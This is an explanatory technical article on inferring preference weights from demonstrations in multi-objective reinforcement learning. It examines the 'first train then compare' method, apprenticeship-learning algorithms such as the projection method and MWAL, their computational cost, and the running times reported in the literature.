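# Judging an inferred preference by retraining an agent on it: the "first train then compare" method, its cost and its alternatives

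## What is being inferred, and when is the inference correct?

Preference inference means estimating, from a record of an agent's or person's behavior, how much weight they give to each of several known objectives. It belongs to multi-objective reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to do well on more than one goal at once. Preference inference is useful because people are bad at putting numbers on their own trade-offs. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a portfolio manager who cares more about future profit than about risk. The manager probably can't say whether the weight on profit should be 0.7 or 0.8, but it may be possible to infer the weight from the manager's trades.

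A common way to check inferred preference weights is to train a new agent on them and see whether it performs like the demonstrator. This procedure is called "first train then compare". How strongly a match supports the inference depends on how we define a correct inference, and more than one definition is reasonable.

### Reinforcement learning with several objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with later rewards counting a little less. Training adjusts the policy until the expected return is as high as the agent can get it.

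With several objectives, the reward at each step is a vector with one entry per objective. The totals a policy collects on each objective form its return vector V. For example, a submarine that loses one point per move and takes four moves to reach a treasure worth 8 has V = (-4, 8).

Return vectors have no natural order of merit. (-4, 8) is better than (-10, 12) on time and worse on treasure, and nothing in the two vectors settles which is better overall. The usual remedy is a weighted sum:

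u = w · V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

Here u is the utility and w is the preference, a list of non-negative weights that sum to 1. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) points out that with this formula, an agent can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and then train with any standard single-objective method. Each candidate preference therefore defines one ordinary training job.

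The weights can be made to sum to 1, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves every comparison between policies unchanged. They set the exchange rates between objectives, so with 0.6 on treasure and 0.4 on time, one unit of treasure is worth one and a half moves. The weights therefore depend on the units. If treasure is counted in tens, the same trade-off has a weight of about 0.94 on treasure.

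### Known objectives, missing weights

Inverse reinforcement learning is the older and more general problem of finding a reward function that would explain some observed behaviour. The observer may not know at all what the demonstrator cares about. In preference inference, the observer already knows the reward on each objective and has to infer only the weights, which amount to four free numbers when there are five objectives. The two problems are closely related. Lu (2023), in *Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making*, notes that inverse reinforcement learning also tends to look for a set of linear parameters, with features of the state instead of objectives.

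Lu states two assumptions behind the approach, both of them strong. The first is that the demonstrator follows an optimal or nearly optimal policy. The second is that, given such a policy, the demonstrator's average rewards depend only on the preference and on how the environment works. If a demonstrator wastes moves out of clumsiness, a naive observer would infer that they don't mind wasting them.

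*Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024), the journal version of the 2023 preprint, uses "preference" to mean a linear weight vector over known objectives. It explicitly distinguishes this from what the word often means elsewhere in machine learning, a person's ranking of one piece of behaviour above another.

### Three policies, two borders

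A small example carries most of the ideas. Suppose the submarine has three policies to choose from, with these return vectors (time first, treasure second):

- A = (-1, 1), a nearly worthless treasure next door
- B = (-4, 8), a decent treasure a few moves away
- C = (-10, 12), the best treasure, far off

Let w be the weight on treasure, so that the weight on time is 1 − w. The utilities are:

- u(A) = −(1 − w) + w = 2w − 1
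- u(B) = −4(1 − w) + 8w = 12w − 4
- u(C) = −10(1 − w) + 12w = 22w − 10

Each utility is a straight line in w. The lines for A and B cross where 2w − 1 = 12w − 4, which gives w = 0.3, and the lines for B and C cross at w = 0.6. So A is best below 0.3, B between 0.3 and 0.6, and C above 0.6.

The exchange rates give the same result. Going from A to B takes three extra moves and yields seven extra units of treasure, so the trip is worthwhile when a unit of treasure is worth more than 3/7 of a move, which is the exchange rate at w = 0.3. Going from B to C takes six extra moves and yields only four extra units, so a demonstrator will make that trip only if they value a unit of treasure at more than one and a half moves.

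A weight region is the set of all preferences for which the same policy is best. The example has three: 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.6, and 0.6 to 1. The values 0.3 and 0.6, where the best policy changes, are called corner weights because plotting the three lines and keeping only the highest at each w gives a bent line with a corner at each change of policy. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, Assael and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the term with such a plot, which has three value vectors and two corners. With three or more objectives, the regions are flat-sided parts of a higher-dimensional space, and the corner weights are the points where their borders meet.

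A convex coverage set is a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible weight vector. Here it is {A, B, C}. It can exclude sensible policies, such as a fourth policy D = (-7, 9), which is quicker than C and richer than B. D's utility is 16w − 7, which is never the highest, because D overtakes B only above w = 0.75, where C already beats both. A demonstrator who deliberately chooses D may know what they want, but no weighted sum describes it, so preference inference in this linear form has no correct answer. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with a mine owner who prefers a site with a little of two minerals to richer sites with only one.

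Corner weights also reduce the calculation in *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) from an infinite space of weight vectors to a finite list.

### Three standards of correctness

Suppose the true weight on treasure is 0.31 and a method returns 0.59. As an estimate of the weight, this is poor, since it is off by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. But both weights select policy B, so an agent with the inferred weight would do exactly what the demonstrator did.

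Three standards are in play in the literature, and it helps to keep them apart.

**The same numbers.** The inferred weights equal the true ones, or come close under some measure of numerical error.

Under the standard that Lu and colleagues defend in their 2024 article, an inferred preference is correct if it lies in the same weight region as the true one, meaning that both sets of weights select the same policy. To allow for imperfect demonstrators, they add a looser version that treats two policies as equivalent when their demonstrations differ by no more than a threshold δ. They require δ to be small enough that policies from different regions stay distinguishable.

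An inference can count as correct if it gives **nearly the same utility**, meaning that the best policy for the inferred weights is almost as good, under the demonstrator's true weights, as the best policy for those true weights. The shortfall is the regret. Lu and colleagues included a related measure in the 2023 preprint because two different weight vectors can deliver similar utilities. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to sets of policies: for any weight vector, an ε-convex coverage set contains a policy that falls short of the best by at most ε. In the example, {A, C} is such a set with ε = 1.5, because leaving out B loses at most 1.5, at w = 0.45.

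Regret has to be calculated with the true weights for both policies. Policy B is worth −0.28 under a true weight of 0.31 and 3.08 under an inferred weight of 0.59. Comparing these values would give a large error even though the two behaviours are identical.

The standards come apart quickly:

| True weight | Inferred weight | Numerical gap | Best policies | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.28 | B and B | 0 |
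| 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.02 | A and B | 0.10 |
| 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.30 | A and B | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 | A and B | 2.50 |

If the true weight is 0.29, an inferred weight of 0.31 is numerically close but in the wrong region, and the demonstrator loses almost no utility. Lu and colleagues call this situation "plausible but incorrect", and it is their reason for distrusting direct comparison of weights. An inferred weight of 0.59 is numerically far off and also in the wrong region, but the demonstrator loses exactly the same amount of utility. The regret here depends only on how far the true weight lies from the border between the two regions.

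Lu and colleagues warn that a small error in the weights can produce a significantly different policy. That is true, but the damage has a ceiling. Write V for the best return vector under the true weights w, and V′ for the best one under the inferred weights w′. The regret is w · (V − V′). Because V′ is best under w′, the quantity w′ · (V − V′) can't be positive, and subtracting it can only make the total larger. So:

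regret ≤ (w − w′) · (V − V′)

If the weights are close, the right-hand side is small unless the two return vectors are far apart. A small error in the inferred weights can therefore change the behaviour completely and still reduce utility only slightly. The loss becomes large when the objectives have large total returns, or when the agent trained on w′ does not reach the optimum for w′, in which case the inequality no longer applies.

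The right standard depends on how the inferred preference will be used. Low regret is enough for acting on the demonstrator's behalf in the same environment. Predicting what the demonstrator would do in a different environment also requires accurate weights, because the weight regions change with the environment. If policy B were no longer available, for example, the only border would be at 0.45, where A and C give equal utility. The weights 0.31 and 0.59, which were interchangeable while B was available, would then fall on opposite sides of it. An agent that acted on 0.59 would travel to the far treasure and lose 2.8 units of utility, as measured by a demonstrator whose weight is 0.31. Lu's proposed application, in which one agent infers an opponent's preferences to gain an advantage, may well require this more demanding kind of prediction.

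### The test environments

Experiments on this question repeatedly use three simulated worlds. The demonstrators are trained agents whose preference weights the experimenters chose, so the inferred preference can be compared with the true one. A human demonstrator's true preference is never available for this comparison, and Lu and colleagues leave real human demonstrations to future work.

**Convex Deep Sea Treasure** is the full-sized version of the submarine example. The submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid, loses one point per move, and finishes when it reaches any of ten treasures. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) used it alongside an older game, Deep Sea Treasure, in which eight of the ten treasures have the same problem as policy D. They trained agents on both games with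 100 different weight vectors. In the older game, the final policies reached only the nearest and farthest treasures. In the convex version, which has altered treasure values, they reached all ten.

Mannion and colleagues list the ten return vectors, and the corner weights follow by the arithmetic of the three-policy example:

| Treasure | Moves | Best when the weight on treasure is |
|---|---|---|
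| 1 | 1 | below 0.057 |
| 34 | 3 | 0.057 to 0.077 |
| 58 | 5 | 0.077 to 0.091 |
| 78 | 7 | 0.091 to 0.111 |
| 86 | 8 | 0.111 to 0.143 |
| 92 | 9 | 0.143 to 0.167 |
| 112 | 13 | 0.167 to 0.200 |
| 116 | 14 | 0.200 to 0.333 |
| 122 | 17 | 0.333 to 0.500 |
| 124 | 19 | above 0.500 |

These agree with the rounded ranges that Lu and colleagues use to mark answers right or wrong. The regions vary greatly in width. Seven of the ten lie below 0.2, and the region for the treasure worth 58 is only 0.014 wide, while the region for the richest treasure covers half the scale. For the richest treasure, the methods in the 2023 preprint returned weights from 0.65 to 0.98, all of which counted as correct.

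The unevenness also affects the scores. In 2023 Lu and colleagues computed accuracy over the ten treasures, with one case for each. In 2024 they computed it over a fine grid of weights, on which about half the cases belong to the richest treasure. A useless method that always output 0.75 would score 10% under the 2023 calculation and roughly 50% under the 2024 one.

**Traffic**, like the remaining environment, comes from *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Källström and Heintz, 2019). An agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to collect two items from the upper corners, with a road full of moving cars in between. The five objectives are the number of steps, items collected, traffic rules broken (by stepping on the road), collisions with cars, and bumps into walls. Each item collected gives a reward of 1, and each occurrence of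 anything else gives −1.

The experiments use four weight vectors with distinct styles of behaviour, from "always safe", which takes the long way round, to "always fast", which cuts across the road and accepts the risk. In the order just given, "fast and safe" is (0.05, 0.47, 0.00, 0.47, 0.01) and "slow and safe" is (0.01, 0.49, 0.00, 0.49, 0.01), so no entry differs by more than 0.04. But the weight on steps is five times as large in "fast and safe", and that determines whether the agent prefers a longer path when traffic is bad.

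In **Item Gathering**, the agent moves about a grid with randomly placed green, red and yellow items, which it shares with a second agent hard-coded to go for the red ones. The six objectives are time, bumps into walls, one for each colour of item, and the number of red items that the other agent collects. Depending on the weight of this last objective, the agent helps or competes with the other one. In the "generous" scenario, for instance, the agent gives no weight to collecting red items itself and leaves them to the other agent.

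Nobody has a full list of the best return vectors for Traffic or Item Gathering, so experimenters can't draw up a table of regions like the one above. They must instead compare the weights, or the rewards that the weights lead to.

In Item Gathering, the "competitive" scenario originally puts a weight of −20 on the other agent's success, which does not fit the definition of a preference as non-negative weights. To fit that definition, Lu and colleagues made the weight positive in the 2023 preprint and added a yes-or-no flag for cooperation. As a result, the competitive and cooperative scenarios have the same weight vector, (0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.15, 0.30). An observer who recovered all six weights perfectly would still need the flag to know whether the agent was trying to help the other agent or hinder it.

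## How does "first train then compare" work?

First train then compare (FTTC) judges candidate weights by the behaviour they produce, so an observer can use it without knowing the demonstrator's true weights.

### The loop

The literature usually writes μ for the agent's return vector and μ_E for the demonstrator's, with E for "expert". The procedure is then:

1. Propose a preference w. In the first round this can be a random guess or equal weights.
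2. Train a new agent from scratch to maximise the weighted sum of rewards under w.
3. Run the trained agent, many times if the environment is random, and average its totals to get μ.
4. Compare μ with μ_E.
5. If they are close enough, accept w and stop. Otherwise revise w and go back to step 2.

An inference round is one pass through steps 2 to 5. The method is slow because step 2 is a complete reinforcement-learning job.

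The name "first train then compare" dates from January 2024, when Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) used it in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Residential Energy Management*, a study of how a household weighs comfort against the cost of electricity. They applied it to two earlier methods, the projection method of Ikenaga and Arai (2018) and the multiplicative-weights method of Takayama and Arai (2022). Lu and colleagues meant the name as a criticism, to contrast those methods with their own, which trains one agent for all preferences.

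In their definition, performance means the reward collected over a run, and an inference counts as correct if the trained agent's performance is close to the demonstrator's. They don't say how close, or by what measure, so whoever uses the test has to choose both. In the submarine example, if the demonstrator follows policy C, with return (-10, 12), and the trained agent follows policy B, with return (-4, 8), they differ by six moves and four units of treasure. The straight-line distance between the two return vectors is 7.2, and the mean squared error is 26. Like the weights, both figures depend on the units. If treasure is counted in tens, the distance falls to 6.01, and almost all of it comes from the moves.

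When Lu and colleagues ran the two older methods for their 2023 preprint, they ended each search once the difference between the two sets of rewards had converged, without requiring it to fall within a fixed tolerance. The difference can converge without being small, so a search under this rule may return an answer even when the two sets of rewards don't match.

### Apprenticeship learning

The loop predates its name by twenty years. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a program to learn a task such as highway driving by watching an expert. A driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could write down how much weight each factor should get.

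They describe each state of the world by features, which are numbers between 0 and 1. One feature might record whether the car has just hit another car. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features. The feature expectations of a policy π are the totals it can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Here φ(s) is the list of features in state s, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. If objectives replace the features, μ(π) is the return vector, and the policy's value is w · μ(π), as before.

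Comparing these totals makes sense because of a simple inequality. For any weight vector w of length at most 1,

|w · μ − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖μ − μ_E‖

where the right-hand side is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. An agent whose totals lie within ε of the expert's therefore does almost exactly as well as the expert, whatever weights the expert really has. The observer never needs to find those weights. Abbeel and Ng say plainly that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward function, and for their purpose it didn't have to, since they wanted a good driver. Preference inference borrows the comparison and keeps the weights, which in 2004 were only a means of finding the next policy to try.

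Their algorithm starts from a random policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list.

Finding the widest margin requires a special solver, so Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the **projection method**. It keeps a running point μ̄, which is a blend of the feature expectations found so far. After each training it draws a line from μ̄ through the new agent's μ and moves μ̄ to the point on that line nearest to μ_E. The next weights are

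w = μ_E − μ̄

so they point from the blend straight towards the expert. The search ends when the remaining distance is at most ε. Nothing after the choice of starting policy is random.

The submarine shows how this works. The demonstrator follows C, and the search starts from a clumsy policy R = (-20, 3).

- The first weights are C − R = (10, 9). Scaled to sum to 1, they put 0.47 on treasure, so the trained agent learns B.
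- The point nearest to C on the line from R to B is about (-8.3, 6.6), which makes the next weights (-1.7, 5.4).
- Of the policies in the example, C scores highest under these weights. The trained agent follows C, the distance drops to zero, and the search ends.

The search has found the right policy in two trainings, but the last weights can't serve as a preference. The weight on time is negative, so an agent acting on it would be rewarded for every wasted move. Abbeel and Ng allow negative weights, which is fine for their purpose because they discard the weights. Anyone who uses the projection method to infer preferences has to add a way to keep the weights non-negative.

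Abbeel and Ng's stopping rule also differs from FTTC's. It measures the distance from the expert to a mixture of policies, and the output can be a mixture that picks one policy at random at the start of each run. Suppose a demonstrator follows B half the time and C the other half, for an average of (-7, 10). Only a treasure weight of 0.6 explains this, because it makes B and C equally good. An even mixture of B and C reproduces the average exactly. A single agent trained on 0.6 will normally settle on one of the two and miss the average by three moves and two units of treasure, so FTTC with a tight tolerance would reject 0.6 even though it is the only correct weight.

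Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions finish, after a number of rounds that grows roughly as k log k for k features. They tested both on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 blocks, only a few of which carried a reward. Over 30 rounds, averaged across 40 runs, both approached the expert at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly ahead.

### Weights as an opponent's moves

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) recasts the problem as a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy to try to beat the expert, while an opponent chooses the weights to try to make the apprentice do as badly as possible compared with the expert. Syed and Schapire assume it is known in advance whether each feature is good or bad, so they require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Lu and colleagues define a preference the same way, and this definition rules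 out the negative weight on time.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), starts by giving all features equal weight. In each round, the apprentice learns the best policy for the current weights and measures its feature expectations. The algorithm then multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how the apprentice compares with the expert, so that features on which the apprentice falls short gain weight relative to those on which it is ahead. Syed and Schapire note that each round has two computationally demanding parts, finding an optimal policy (step 2 of the loop) and measuring it (step 3), and that the projection method has the same two.

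MWAL has no counterpart to step 5. It runs for T rounds, a number fixed beforehand, and then returns a mixed policy that gives each of the T learned policies an equal chance of being used. The guarantee is that this mixture will do at least about as well as the expert under the unknown true weights. The number of rounds needed grows with log k instead of k log k, but this worst-case number is still large. With two features, a discount factor of 0.99 and no other sources of error, the formula gives about 31,000 rounds to come within 3 units of the expert, on a scale where a return can reach 100.

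The guarantee does not cover the weights. In the game, the opponent chooses them to expose the apprentice's weaknesses, and the paper does not prove that the final weights resemble what the demonstrator wants. However, if an agent that is optimal for weights w collects exactly what the demonstrator collected, then the demonstrator's behaviour is also optimal for w. Every difference is then zero, so further updates do not change w. A search that settles on a perfect match has therefore found a preference that explains the demonstration, though it may be one of many.

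### From features to objectives

Ikenaga and Arai, and later Takayama and Arai, applied these two algorithms to problems with several known objectives. It is less clear how the earlier method chooses its next weights.

The 2023 preprint by Lu and colleagues says that Ikenaga and Arai's projection method starts from a random preference and then searches at random. Their journal article says that the method samples each candidate at random from the preference space and trains a new agent for each one, which it calls a "sample-and-try-out" pattern. This description is odd because Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, also called the projection method, uses a formula to compute every weight vector from the previous results.

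Ikenaga and Arai's later work also fits poorly with the description "random search". *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Ikenaga and Arai, 2024) presents a method based on inverse reinforcement learning that estimates each objective's weight from a sequence of decisions. It cites Abbeel and Ng, and its summary of the method mentions no random sampling. This isn't conclusive, since the article came six years after the original paper, which was only two pages long. But "random search" more likely describes the version that Lu and colleagues built for their experiments, and the original probably computed its weights. Lu and colleagues' results for the projection method are therefore best read as results for random search.

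Random search gains almost no information from a failed round. In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, uniform random draws would need about 70 trainings on average to land in the narrow region of weights for the treasure worth 58, and about two for the richest treasure. A method that computes its next weights from the mismatch can in principle move directly toward the narrow region.

Takayama and Arai's method does use the mismatch. It combines MWAL with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions, so it can cope with environments too large for a table of states. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the method moves the weights in the direction given by the difference between the demonstrator's totals and the agent's. It still trains an agent from scratch in every round. They print the update as:

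w_n ← w_n · (1 + √(2 log k / N))^−(μ_n − μ_En)

- w_n is the weight on objective n.
- k is the number of objectives.
- N is the total number of rounds.
- μ_n is the trained agent's total on objective n, and μ_En is the demonstrator's.

The logarithm is natural, as in Syed and Schapire's version. The number in the large brackets is always above 1, so a weight grows when its exponent is positive, which happens when the agent collects less than the demonstrator on that objective. The weight shrinks if the agent collects more. The new weights generally don't sum to 1. Syed and Schapire rescale them at the start of every round, but the printed formula leaves out this step.

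### A run with two trainings

Suppose the submarine's demonstrator follows C without mistakes. There are two objectives (k = 2), and we allow N = 50 rounds. The search starts from equal weights.

An agent trained on the weights (0.5, 0.5) learns policy B, because 0.5 lies between the corner weights 0.3 and 0.6. Its return vector is (-4, 8), while the demonstrated one is (-10, 12), so the agent scores six points higher on time and four points lower on treasure.

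The base of the update is 1 + √(2 × 0.693 / 50), or about 1.167. So:

- time: 0.5 × 1.167⁻⁶ ≈ 0.198
- treasure: 0.5 × 1.167⁴ ≈ 0.926

These add up to 1.124, and dividing by that sum gives weights of about (0.18, 0.82).

| Round | Weights (time, treasure) | Policy learned | Agent's return | Agent minus demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | B | (-4, 8) | (6, -4) |
| 2 | (0.18, 0.82) | C | (-10, 12) | (0, 0) |

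The second agent matches the demonstrator exactly, so the search stops after two of its 50 rounds with a weight of 0.82 on treasure. The demonstrator's true weight could be anything above 0.6, and the search arrives at 0.82 because of its starting point and the size of the update. If the search had started at 0.7, the first agent would already have followed C, and the answer would have been 0.7.

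### How large should the update be?

The printed update differs from Syed and Schapire's in one respect that can decide whether the search works. The base is the same. But where Lu and colleagues have the plain difference μ_n − μ_En in the exponent, Syed and Schapire have

((1 − γ)(μ_n − μ_En) + 2) / 4

The features lie between −1 and 1, so this expression always falls between 0 and 1, which limits how far each round can move the weights. The added 2 doesn't affect the final weights, because it changes them all by the same factor and the rescaling cancels it. That leaves the difference multiplied by (1 − γ)/4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the exponent in the printed update is 400 times as large as this.

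In the three-policy example, the larger exponent helps. Under the original scaling, the first update would move the weight on treasure from 0.5 to 0.501. The weight would need 106 such updates to pass 0.6, more than twice the budget of 50, so the search would end with the agent still following B. Such slow movement is a problem for anyone who wants to read the final weights, but not for Syed and Schapire, who average over all the rounds.

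The printed update overshoots on the full-sized Convex Deep Sea Treasure, where returns are much larger. Suppose the demonstrator goes for the treasure worth 78, which takes seven moves and is best when the weight on treasure is between 0.091 and 0.111. Starting from equal weights with N = 50, the agent goes for the treasure worth 122 or the one worth 124, which tie. The update then cuts the weight on treasure to less than 0.001. The next agent picks up the nearest treasure, worth 1, and the following update overshoots that range again, raising the weight above 0.97.

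Yet in the 2023 preprint, Lu and colleagues report that MWAL gave the correct 0.10 for this treasure and got nine of the ten treasures right from perfect demonstrations. Their program probably included a step missing from the formula, such as shrinking the returns first.

In the Traffic environment, the results look more like the effect of an update that is too large. With perfect demonstrations in all four scenarios, MWAL put a weight of 0.99 or 1.00 on the number of steps and almost nothing on the other objectives. The true weight on steps was never above 0.12. Steps are likely to produce the largest totals, since there are only two items to collect, so without rescaling their weight would change the most. In the journal article, Lu and colleagues attribute MWAL's weak performance to imperfect demonstrations and random environments. Because the demonstrations were perfect in these four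 scenarios, only the randomness could explain the results, and a badly scaled update could explain them too. The results are weak evidence against MWAL itself until someone repeats the runs with rescaled returns.

### Testing in every round or once at the end

In the methods described so far, the test is part of the search for weights. The observer uses each comparison to decide whether to continue, and MWAL also uses it to determine the next weights. Training and comparing can also serve as a final check on weights found by another method.

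In the energy study, Lu and colleagues criticise FTTC for training an agent in every round, but they also train agents to check the weights they infer. A simulated household runs its washing machine by fixed rules in three scenarios, which favour comfort, low cost, or a mixture of the two. Lu and colleagues infer a weight vector for each scenario with their own method, which does not train an agent in every round. They then train a new agent on each inferred vector using one day of data, let it run the machine for seven days, and compare its cost and comfort totals with the household's for the same week. They already had an agent that could act on any weights, but trained separate ones because training is more stable with fixed weights. They judged the totals to be close and took this as further support for the inferred weights.

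This method needs one training run per inferred preference, instead of one per round of a search. A match is also stronger evidence here than in a search. A search stops when it finds a match, so every successful search ends with one. That match shows that the search worked, but counting it again as confirmation of the answer would be circular. The energy study fixed the weights before training the new agents, so the comparison could have shown a mismatch.

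A failed final check shows that something is wrong but, unlike MWAL, gives the observer no rule for correcting it. When the agent falls short on treasure, MWAL raises the weight on treasure. After a failed final check, the fault may lie in the training of the new agent rather than in the weights.

In simulations, where the true preference is known, researchers can use a final comparison to rank whole methods. For environments without a known list of best policies, Lu and colleagues, in their journal article, score an inference by the squared difference between the rewards collected under the inferred weights and under the true weights. They use an agent acting on the true weights instead of the demonstration, so a clumsy demonstrator can't distort the comparison.

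## What does the repeated training cost?

Most of FTTC's cost comes from training a new agent in every round. If we measure that cost in environment steps, meaning single moves in the simulated world, then:

total steps = demonstrators × rounds × seeds × steps per training

The factors multiply, so a search can require a lot of training even when each factor is modest. In the household energy study, Lu and colleagues trained their agent for 20,000 episodes. Each episode appears to cover one day in hourly steps, which makes about 480,000 steps. If every FTTC training took that many, an observer who searched for 50 rounds, with three agents per round, for each of three households would need 216 million steps. This is probably too high for FTTC, since Lu and colleagues' agent had to learn to act on any weights, and an agent with one fixed preference should need fewer episodes. Even so, all of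 this training has to happen in simulation, because 20,000 days is almost 55 years.

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. Two agents trained on the same candidate weights with different seeds can end up with different policies, and if one fails to learn, the observer may reject a correct preference. If training succeeds four times out of five, correct weights fail the test 20% of the time with one seed, but with three seeds, all three trainings fail only 0.8% of the time. The observer should then keep the agent with the highest utility under the candidate weights, because keeping the one that looks most like the demonstrator could let a badly trained agent match by accident.

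The formula leaves out the runs that measure the trained agent, which usually take little compute. A hundred such runs add only 0.5% to a training of 20,000 episodes.

### Bounds on the number of rounds

Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithms finish after a number of rounds of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

where k is the number of features, γ is the discount factor and ε is the allowed distance from the expert. For MWAL, Syed and Schapire prove that it is enough to run

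T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

rounds, where ε′ is a third of the allowed shortfall if there are no other sources of error.

Both bounds depend heavily on the tolerance. The largest possible total on a feature is 1/(1 − γ), so ε(1 − γ) is the tolerance as a fraction of that total. Halving the tolerance multiplies MWAL's bound by four, and Abbeel and Ng's by slightly more. Neither formula includes the size of the environment, so a bigger environment makes each training longer but doesn't increase the bound on the number of rounds.

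MWAL's slower growth with k is a large saving when there are many features. Preference inference usually involves only a handful of objectives, and there the advantage disappears. Abbeel and Ng's proof includes explicit constants, so we can compare the two bounds at a tolerance of 3%:

| Objectives | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,000 | 31,000 |
| 5 | 48,000 | 72,000 |
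| 10 | 104,000 | 104,000 |
| 64 | 794,000 | 187,000 |

The bounds cross at about ten objectives, more than any of the three test environments has. The comparison is rough because the two proofs assume different ranges for the features and guarantee slightly different things.

In practice people run far fewer rounds than the proof allows. Abbeel and Ng also tested their method on a driving simulator with 15 features. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, so it solved 150 reinforcement-learning problems in total. At a 3% tolerance, the proof would have allowed about 162,000 rounds per style. The learned policies imitated the styles, but Abbeel and Ng chose the final policy for each style by inspection, so the experiment doesn't show how many rounds an automatic stopping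 rule would need.

### Searching a grid of weights

A search that ignores the mismatch has to rely on covering the space of weights. With k objectives and a grid of step 1/h, the number of weight vectors is the binomial coefficient C(h + k − 1, k − 1):

| Objectives | Step 0.1 | Step 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 3 | 66 | 5,151 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 4,598,126 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 96,560,646 |

Traffic has five objectives and Item Gathering has six. Training an agent for every weight vector on a grid with a step of 0.1 would take a thousand trainings for Traffic. That might be feasible on a fast computer, but the grid is too coarse. The "fast and safe" and "slow and safe" styles both have (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) as their nearest grid point, and that vector gives time no weight.

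Lu and colleagues say in their 2023 preprint that training an agent in every round makes the time needed grow exponentially with the number of objectives, k. This fairly describes a search that has to cover a fine grid, but not MWAL, whose bound grows only with log k.

Random search can succeed long before it has covered the grid if the right weight region is wide. Convex Deep Sea Treasure has 101 weight vectors on a grid of step 0.01. The region for the richest treasure contains 50 of them, but four of the ten regions contain only two each. Hitting a particular one of these four takes about 50 random draws on average, each with its own training. There is a 37% chance that 50 draws all miss, and it takes 150 draws to be 95% sure of a hit. A search that never repeats a grid point needs 34 draws on average.

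### Measured running times

Lu and colleagues timed the two older methods against their own, dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI), in the preprint and again in the 2024 journal article, on the same three environments. DWPI trains one agent for all preferences, then trains a second network to infer the weights from a demonstration.

The preprint reports percentage improvements in "time requirements", and the journal article reports how many percent "faster" DWPI was. The table shows both as time saved, so 50% means half the time and a speed-up factor of 2. If "94.83% faster" meant 94.83% more speed instead, the factor would be only 1.9. "Random search" here is the papers' version of the projection method.

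| Environment | Compared with | Time saved, 2023 | Factor | Time saved, 2024 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Random search | 76.73% | 4.3 | 94.83% | 19.3 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | MWAL | 70.83% | 3.4 | 88.35% | 8.6 |
| Item Gathering | Random search | 30.92% | 1.4 | 81.67% | 5.5 |
| Item Gathering | MWAL | 29.24% | 1.4 | 49.85% | 2.0 |
| Traffic | Random search | 15.62% | 1.2 | 88.41% | 8.6 |
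| Traffic | MWAL | 16.13% | 1.2 | 68.02% | 3.1 |

DWPI was faster in every comparison, but how much faster varied widely. In Traffic, it beat random search by a factor of 1.2 in one paper and 8.6 in the other.

The discrepancy may arise because the two papers' reported times cover different steps. Lu and colleagues state in the journal article that DWPI's time includes training both the agent and the inference network. This isn't stated in the preprint, but its time must also include most of that training. The inference network trains in seconds, and DWPI then infers a preference in under a second. If the preprint's time covered only those two steps, the older methods would have had to train deep reinforcement-learning agents repeatedly in little more time than that.

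A likelier explanation is how long the older methods ran. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues gave every algorithm a similar time budget, so running times couldn't differ much, and also stopped the older methods once the difference in rewards converged. The Traffic results fit this, since random search and MWAL came out within a percentage point of each other despite looking for weights in very different ways. The journal article mentions only the convergence rule. There, MWAL took 36% to 44% as long as random search, as one would expect if using the mismatch shortens the search.

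A convergence rule alone can account for most of the training. Suppose a program stops random search after 20 rounds without improvement. For the richest treasure, it finds the answer in about two rounds, then trains 20 more agents to check that nothing is better. The factor for DWPI then depends mostly on the choice of 20 rounds. In a deterministic world like this one, a program could stop at the first exact match.

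Training time also depends on the learning algorithm. For a fair comparison, Lu and colleagues used the same algorithms for the older methods as for DWPI. Those algorithms are built to handle changing weights, but an FTTC round needs an agent for only one weight vector. If the extra flexibility made each round longer, the older methods would look slower than they have to be.

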